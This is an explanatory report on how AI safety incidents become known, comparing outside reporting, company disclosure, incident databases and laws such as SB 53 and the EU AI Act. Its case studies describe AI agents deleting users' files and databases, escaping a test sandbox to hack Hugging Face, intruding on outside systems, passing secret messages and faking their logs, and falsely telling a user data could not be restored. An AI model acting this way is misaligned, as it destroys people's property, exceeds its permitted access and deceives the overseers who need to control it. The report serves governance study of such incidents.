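# Public and Third-Party Reporting of AI Safety Incidents as an Alternative to Company Disclosure

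## AI incidents and the people who can report them

In public reporting of AI incidents, people outside an AI company, such as users, researchers, journalists and civil groups, disclose failures of its systems or collect accounts of them from public sources. Company disclosure instead comes from the developer (the organisation that builds a model) or the deployer (the organisation that uses it in a product or service), which tells the public, other companies or a regulator what went wrong. Companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons to withhold much of it, which raises the question of how far public reporting can replace company disclosure.

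AI incident reporting is a young field. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, still called "AI incident" an emerging term in 2024. In March of that year, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found five databases of AI incidents or related matters such as lawsuits. Databases of this kind relied mainly on reports from the public, volunteer data entry and irregular donations, according to CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*. The five included the AI Incident Database, where human editors write up each case, and the OECD's own monitor, which collects news stories and adds AI-written summaries.

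### A deleted home directory

On July 10, 2026, a coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer by itself) deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI investor. The agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, running in the company's programming tool Codex. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the deletion happened during a cleanup task, when a sub-agent assigned to review the work got a folder's location wrong and ran a command that erases a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation. Shumer stopped the command before it finished. His post about the incident on X drew 4.5 million views, and within days other developers were describing their own losses of files and databases.

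OpenAI then investigated what Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, called "a handful of reports". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Sottiaux's findings on his blog on July 16 (Willison (2026)). Programs find a user's home directory through a setting called `$HOME`. The model tried to point that setting at a temporary folder, and then mistakenly deleted the real home directory. This happened mostly when Codex had full access to the machine and ran without a sandbox, which confines an agent to a limited area, and without auto review, a check that blocks risky commands. Shumer acknowledged choosing full access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

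Shumer knew what he had asked for and what he had lost, but he could not tell from his own machine whether the same thing was happening to anyone else. OpenAI could compare his case with others and find the setting they had in common. It also had relevant knowledge from before the release. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI wrote that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, though still at low rates. eWeek cited an example from the same document in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent failed to find them, chose three different ones without asking, and force-deleted the workspaces on them. The case was internal, and the public would probably not have learned of it without the system card.

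Journalists and researchers had the posts, the system card and Sottiaux's statement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* also reports OpenAI's claim that such deletions are extremely rare. Journalists and researchers could not test that claim because only OpenAI knows how many sessions ran without trouble.

### Who sees what

OpenAI both built the model and ran the product that deleted Shumer's files. In other cases, the evidence is spread across more organisations. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. This was the live database that PocketOS's customers depend on, and the cloud company Railway hosted it.

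The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent also destroyed every backup, causing "significant data loss". Railway could see more of what happened. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote on the company's behalf that the agent had found an access token on the customer's machine and used it to send a deletion request. According to the article, the backups only looked unavailable in the customer's interface, and Railway restored all the data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also mentions a recovery. Railway had a reputation to protect, but parts of its account are unflattering. A deletion that a person made in its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately, with no option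 to undo it.

| Party, with its place in the PocketOS case | What it sees | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Affected user (PocketOS) | The outcome, its own instructions, the agent's messages | The cause; whether others met the same failure |
| Deployer (Cursor) | Logs of sessions in its own product | The full loss to the user; the model's behaviour in other products |
| Developer (Anthropic) | Its own test results; patterns across all users, as far as its privacy terms allow | Local settings; harm that happens outside the exchange with the model |
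| Outside service the agent acted on (Railway) | The request that arrived; the true state of the data | Why the agent sent the request |
| Outsider (journalist, researcher, database editor) | Whatever the others publish | Private logs; the number of uses that went well |

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. Even developers can miss what their own systems are doing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its own agents were hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while it was happening. Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure does not separate customers from the services' own engineers, so it is stronger evidence that automated monitoring misses many incidents than that the public would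 catch them.

An AI agent's own account of an incident is often the only explanation a user gets, but it is a poor source. When an agent from the software company Replit wiped a user's database in July 2025, it told him that restoring the data would not work. He then restored it by hand (Fortune, 2025).

### Incident, hazard, near miss and flaw

People who report AI failures need terms for failures that have caused harm and for those that have not yet. Four terms cover most cases, and the file deletions include an example of each.

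- A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows an undesirable effect, whether or not harm has followed. GPT-5.6's way of redirecting `$HOME` and then deleting it was a flaw before anyone lost a file.
- A hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident: that same behaviour, on a machine where the agent has full access and runs with neither sandbox nor auto review.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Had the agent issued its command and auto review blocked it, Shumer would have had a near miss.
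- An incident is a real event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Shumer's lost files are an incident.

The definitions of flaw, hazard and incident follow *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared form for reporting flaws. Security specialists tend to say "vulnerability" where safety engineers say "hazard". Near misses matter because they reveal a danger without causing harm, and industries with a long safety record routinely collect them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI. Public reporting seems poorly suited to filling that gap. A user whose files survive because a check blocked a command has little reason to post about it and may never learn that it happened, but the blocked command may well be in a company's logs.

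Not everyone draws the lines in the same places. For the OECD, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm of one of four types:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
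- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* classifies potential dangers separately, as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. An attempted deletion that auto review blocked could therefore count as an incident in the database, but at most as a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

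The AI Incident Database's definition also includes "alleged" harms, so its editors need not establish that a harm took place, and their titles often include "reportedly". The OECD's definition has no such qualifier, but the difference is smaller than it seems because the OECD's monitor works from news stories and so relies on allegations too. The summary in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for example, begins with what "multiple developers" had reported.

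The OECD monitor leaves out products that merely might go wrong. When Anthropic launched an "auto mode" for its coding agent Claude Code, with a warning that it could let some risky actions through, the monitor classed the news as "complementary information" on the grounds that there was no actual harm or "clear and credible risk" of future harm (OECD's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026)).

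Neither definition specifies how to count incidents that stem from a single flaw. The AI Incident Database has one record for Shumer's files and another for a software engineer's production database, which GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted the same month. Its editors also group cases under a known incident as "variants" when they have the same causes, harms and AI system. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice between separate records and variants as an open problem in the field.

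### Four routes by which an incident becomes known

People outside a company can learn of an AI incident when the company discloses it, when someone it affected reports it, when an unharmed third party reports it, or when someone gathers information about it from public sources without anyone filing a report.

Companies sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its story of the wrong virtual machines and Anthropic did when it published an assessment, with a transcript, of misaligned actions by its models during cybersecurity exercises. The law can also require disclosure, but the legal triggers are narrow. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. Sidhu and colleagues summarise these as theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk,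 loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model against its own developer that materially raises catastrophic risk. A wiped home directory meets none of these conditions, so SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to disclose Shumer's case if Shumer had kept quiet.

People affected by an AI incident have first-hand evidence and often a strong wish to be heard. In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It deleted about 48,000 of the originals in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the working files, and the agent followed them during a cleanup. The developer described this on Reddit and got more than 1,400 replies in five days, many about his failure to keep proper backups. The post was gone by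 the time InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) retold the story in Ukrainian. Only other people's retellings remained public, and other users could see from them that such a report may draw criticism.

Third parties who were not harmed, such as security researchers, journalists and watchdog groups, tend to report flaws, since they often find the problem by looking for it. Longpre and colleagues write that AI researchers repeatedly asked them where to report flaws that affected several developers at once. The usual answer was several places, each with its own form. These researchers can often reproduce the problem on demand, which few victims can, but they may know little about whether it has hurt anyone.

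Collecting incidents from public sources does not require anyone to report them, only that someone has published something about them for another purpose. The OECD's monitor picked up the GPT-5.6 deletions this way. This method captures only what journalists and others choose to write about, and it can make evidence look stronger than it is. For example, the AI Incident Database's record of Shumer's case includes four articles, but they are not independent evidence because they draw largely on the same few social media posts and on OpenAI's reply.

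CSET instead distinguishes mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, according to who must or may report to an independent body. These categories are useful for drafting laws, but they group victims with journalists, who hold quite different evidence. Employee whistleblowing differs from all four routes because insiders disclose the company's own information without its consent and risk their jobs in a way that outside reporters do not.

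### Two meanings of "alternative"

Public reporting could be an alternative to company disclosure in two senses. It could replace disclosure, so that even if companies published nothing, the public would learn from outsiders' reports what fails, how badly and roughly how often, and the reports would lead to fixes. Or it could supplement and check disclosure, with outsiders reporting incidents that companies miss or leave out and testing the companies' claims.

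Shumer's case gives some support to the first reading. Users made the deletions public, and OpenAI explained them within a week. But that explanation had to come from OpenAI, as did the promised safeguards and everything known about how often the model oversteps. Sidhu and colleagues lean towards the second reading, arguing that public databases reveal incidents a provider's own monitoring may miss but do not replace that monitoring. This point concerns monitoring, not disclosure, since a company could monitor its systems closely and tell nobody. CSET's argument is more directly relevant. Its researchers compared incident reporting in health care, transport and cybersecurity and concluded that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting are each inadequate alone. In health care, reliance on voluntary reports had left out incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

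On either reading, a reporting system has to meet five standards:

- Coverage: a large share of real incidents reaches it, including those whose victims have no audience.
- Accuracy: the event happened, the AI system played the part described, and the record distinguishes fact from allegation.
- Speed: the report arrives while there is still time to spare the next user.
- Privacy: neither the reporter nor anyone who appears in the evidence suffers for it.
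- Effect on practice: somebody with the power to change the system learns of the problem and acts, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour undo to deletions by agents.

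## What AI companies disclose, and what they leave out

Under laws on AI incidents, companies report to government offices, so the public mostly learns what a company decides to publish. Such posts became more common in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents and found three in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real machines in about an hour. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations,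 and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, because the company's first search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company ranked as much less severe. For example, models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case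 than it otherwise would have.

Nobody sets a standard for such posts. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared several disclosures from that summer and found that each gave a different level of detail. It judged the most comprehensive to be the one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which described misbehaviour by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the institute's own tests.

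Companies also exchange information in private. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs channels for this among its members. Its slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, appear as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). They list three kinds of information that the Forum handles:

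- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, meaning exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) or poisoned training data;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons.

The list does not include incidents. A member could share the flaw behind an incident, but none of the headings covers who the victims were or how much they lost. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and it warns against designing information sharing in a way that accidentally triggers a duty to report. If alerting a competitor started a company's deadline for reporting to a regulator, the company would probably alert fewer competitors. Under this arrangement, every large developer may know about a flaw that none of their users has heard of.

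### Why companies avoid writing harm down

Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoping that companies and governments would build their own collections and link them to his. Eight years later, they had not done so on nearly the scale he wanted. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames liability law. A person who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record by definition describes one. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery, so a company's frank account of what its system did, and why, may become evidence against it.

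McGregor thinks the legal risk to companies is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits awaiting the result. Courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. According to McGregor, many companies still collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without mentioning harm. If so, companies hold much of the information in a form that outsiders cannot search.

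He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer but would leave the public no better informed. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments have long collected reports of software vulnerabilities and companies resist such reporting less.

Anthropic's July post suggests that fear of lawsuits does not always keep a company from disclosing an incident. The organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, so it could probably have stayed silent. Instead it put in writing that its model had taken credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of one organisation's production data, which a plaintiff could use against it.

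Other disclosures fit McGregor's account better, and several came only after an outsider had found the incident or asked about it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it had waited to finish its internal investigation. That motive differs from fear of litigation, and the delay alone cannot show which mattered more.

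The disclosures also leave out information that a plaintiff would look for first. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or whether it had acted properly on what it knew. They could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. Anthropic similarly did not say whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before July 23, the day its review began, and members of the US Congress repeated the question in a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office.

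The 2026 cases also provide little evidence about whether companies would disclose the harms that worry McGregor most. They were security failures during testing, where he expects the least resistance to disclosure, and nobody was physically hurt. A company that describes such a failure in detail may still not disclose a chatbot conversation that preceded a death, because of the legal risk. McGregor's examples of that risk are the chatbot company Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and the product liability suits against OpenAI.

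### What the law makes developers report

California, New York and the European Union have each written a duty to report that does not depend on a company's goodwill. California's applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it works) that results in death or bodily injury;
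- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means that the model materially contributes, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to property damage above $1 billion, by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
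- deception by a model against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident" and defines it by outcome. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report these incidents.

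| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act, Article 55 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
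| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority suited to the incident | DIGIT, a new state agency | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Power to fine since August 2026 |

The code of practice binds only companies that sign it, as OpenAI has. The duty to report serious incidents, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires providers to keep track of incidents and report possible corrective measures. A separate duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. Providers of these systems report to market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

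Most of the failures that users complain about fall below all these reporting thresholds. SB 53 does not cover the wiping of Matt Shumer's home directory, and the loss would hardly count as serious harm to property under EU law. The EU definition requires harm, so it also excludes near misses. The deception clause in SB 53 is the California law's only clause that can apply before anyone is hurt, but it concerns deception of the developer, so an agent that misleads its user does not meet it, however large the user's loss.

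Even a reportable incident may stay hidden from the public, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but only of anonymised and aggregated information. The reports can also contain little detail, since the state has to require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description of what happened and whether it involved internal use of the model. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

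The broadest US definition of an incident comes from voluntary guidance that NIST and two federal security agencies published in October 2026, which addresses incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance as covering any significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not it affects an outsider. The guidance also defines near misses and creates channels for reporting them to the government. The White House has said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but in mid-October officials were still designing the process.

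### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox whose only route to the open internet was an internal service that fetched software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

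Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had been inside its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the agent was its own. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent took over four and a half days. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it was an AI company that relied on its own AI-based defences. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered had missed far simpler attacks.

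At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four parts of the law's definition require actual harm on a scale that had not occurred, so only the fourth, on deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that each element of that clause was uncertain. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it was not yet known whether they had tried to hide it. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly than the law words it, as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

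The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. They also object to the clause's structure, because a company or official often needs the details of an incident to decide whether it meets the definition, but the incident report is supposed to provide those details.

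OpenAI did notify the EU. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that Anthropic also informed EU officials about its own case. It is unclear whether the Act obliged OpenAI to report. The breach did not obviously cause any of the listed harms, and the Commission's guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches is not binding. Article 55 also applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was unreleased. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

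These duties depend heavily on someone noticing the incident, as another case shows. In 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits outside researchers with discovering this, rather than OpenAI's monitoring or the AI Office. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, although its leadership had known for weeks. The Commission later acknowledged receiving a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

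### Twenty visa applications

Anyone who came across the German wiki could read its posts. Anthropic's October disclosure included a case that left no such public record. During a test, a Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

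A member of the public probably could not have found this. The evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts and the State Department's incoming files, which outsiders cannot read. Nobody had lost anything, so there was no victim to complain. A government clerk might have seen an odd, unfinished form but would have had little reason to think an AI system sent it. A journalist would not have known to ask the department about applications filed by AI until somebody suggested there were any.

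Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to a police department, which apparently had nothing to connect it to an AI until the company got in touch. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the company told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

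Outsiders added details after Anthropic disclosed the incident. The company's post named no organisations, but press reports identified the State Department and the Philadelphia police, and the police's complaint brought the two-month delay into the coverage. None of this would have happened without the disclosure. For incidents of this kind, public reporting can test and extend a company's account but probably cannot replace it.

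### What companies tell their investors

Securities law partly reverses the incentive that McGregor describes. Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks to investors and can be liable for misleading statements or half-truths. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these disclosures warn of the kinds of harm that AI systems later cause.

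Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted both sets into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and people checked samples of the results. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the researchers could check whether the company had disclosed the type of risk involved beforehand, and whether it did so in its next filing.

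| Was the type of risk disclosed? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem or democratic processes. For example, filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had covered the type of risk that materialised when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but nothing in them matched the case in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets bore that loss, and investors had little reason to care about it. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face more than the harms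 other people suffer.

The 50% figure is based on whether a company had warned of a kind of risk, not whether it had reported the incident. Almost half of the valid matches between incidents and warnings in filings rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The share of undisclosed risks also depends on how finely the categories are drawn. It falls to 42% with seven broad domains instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

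The sample contains only incidents that had already reached a public database, so it cannot show how many incidents companies kept entirely to themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, were private companies during the period and filed no annual reports of this kind, so the comparison covers them only where a listed company had deployed their models. A company could also omit a risk from its filing but describe the incident on its own website.

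### Proposals for a wider duty

Several groups want the law to require more. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Such rules might have covered both the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications, and independent investigators could have pursued the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine. The brief also recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular AI agent, which might have let the Philadelphia police identify what had sent their tip.

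GovAI also proposes a trial of "safe harbour" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. This responds directly to McGregor's problem, but its effect on the public would depend on the terms. Protecting companies from regulators' fines would do the public little harm, but protecting them from lawsuits could leave injured people without compensation, and keeping the reports secret would lose much of their benefit to the public.

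OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposed trigger was conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the visa applications, where the model used a public form.

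More reports also mean more work for companies handling an emergency and for the offices that receive the reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first, a fuller report once the company has contained the incident, and periodic reports for less urgent events. But a reporting timetable doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident, as happened with the German wiki.

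CSET's proposal deals with that weakness by adding sources of reports. Its hybrid system would combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting to an independent body. A national authority would set minimum requirements so that the reports could be compared, and a separate agency would investigate major incidents. CSET wrote the proposal before SB 53 existed and found no significant US legislation on the subject at the time. The system would help most with incidents like Shumer's, where a user sees the damage and no law requires the company to report it. It would help less with the visa applications, which citizens have no way to see and therefore cannot report.

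All these plans assume that the developer has something to disclose. The developer of an open-weight model may have no logs of its use, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of organisations that put a model to use. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread between devices. They also think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file.

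This approach works best where a business has built a product on the model and keeps records of its use. If a private person runs the model at home, there may be no company with anything to report, and the evidence will be on that person's computer or with whoever was harmed.

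## Databases built from news reports

Three public databases record AI incidents without relying on companies to disclose them: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository (short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. All three draw mainly on news coverage, but they select and count incidents differently. By late 2026 the OECD monitor had about eleven times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

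### From a link to an incident number

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link, and its website encourages people to do so even if they are unsure that an event qualifies. However, *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4,932 of 5,866 submissions came from 123 named contributors. Most of these people come across an article about an incident and send it in. Some also set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to look for coverage in other languages.

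An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. The current rules, by Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, as opposed to a general risk or trend?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
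5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To answer the third question, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The deletion of Matt Shumer's files clearly passes this test. A leak of employee data from a company's AI programme does not pass if ordinary access controls failed, because AI was only the purpose of the programme. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people fails the fourth question unless it has more serious consequences. The rules count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Auto review is part of Codex, so a deletion it blocked would usually not count, although the database's one-sentence definition of an incident seems broad enough to include it.

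Articles about dangers that have not yet led to an event can enter the database as "issues", which roughly correspond to the OECD's hazards. Such articles had built up in the review queue because they did not meet the definition of an incident (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*).

If an article passes, the editor checks whether the database already has the event. A later article, a lawsuit or a regulator's finding about the same event goes under the existing incident number. McGregor's original paper on the database, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), argues for keeping several reports of each incident because people often disagree about how to describe it fairly. A different event gets its own number or becomes a variant of a known incident.

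The editor also writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Outside groups can add further labels. CSET's labels describe the type of harm, while a scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures covers technical causes and marks each one as known or potential. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database held more than 750 incidents in 2024, of which 214 had CSET's labels and 188 had the technical ones. CSET refined its definitions and examples over several rounds, but its annotators still disagreed, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed. MIT now runs a tracker in which a language model labels the database's reports. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about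 as well as two experts agree with each other.

### Events that are hard to record

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish when the algorithm became part of the decisions. The harm also continued after the accusations, as many children went into foster care. The database has one record for the whole scandal, but its editors could also have justified one for each family.

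Other failures happen too often to record one by one. If a chatbot has millions of users, even a low rate of false answers can affect thousands of them. Variants are meant to make such repetition manageable, but deliberate misuse may produce more incidents than any list can hold. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at NIST, McGregor (2026) said of misuse that "we are approaching an infinity". Adding up the records may also count the same harm from a disinformation campaign twice, because the rules allow one record for the campaign and another for a notable part of it, such as a single deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI), if each is useful on its own.

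Harm to society is harder still, because there may be no identifiable victim. The database includes a case in which YouTube's recommendations reportedly pushed claims of election fraud towards the users most inclined to believe them. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether any individual user was directly harmed. Such cases seem less likely to qualify under the 2026 rules, which classify studies as issues rather than incidents if they report a pattern without identifying particular events.

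AI's role in an incident can also be uncertain. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page listed a knife attack in Zürich that seriously injured three five-year-old boys. The attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it. It is hard to tell from a news article whether he would have carried out a similar attack without a chatbot. Paeth and colleagues think some questions of this kind cannot be answered, even by the company involved. A disclosure law could give editors access to a developer's logs, but not if the developer never kept them or someone has destroyed them.

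### A second repository and an automatic monitor

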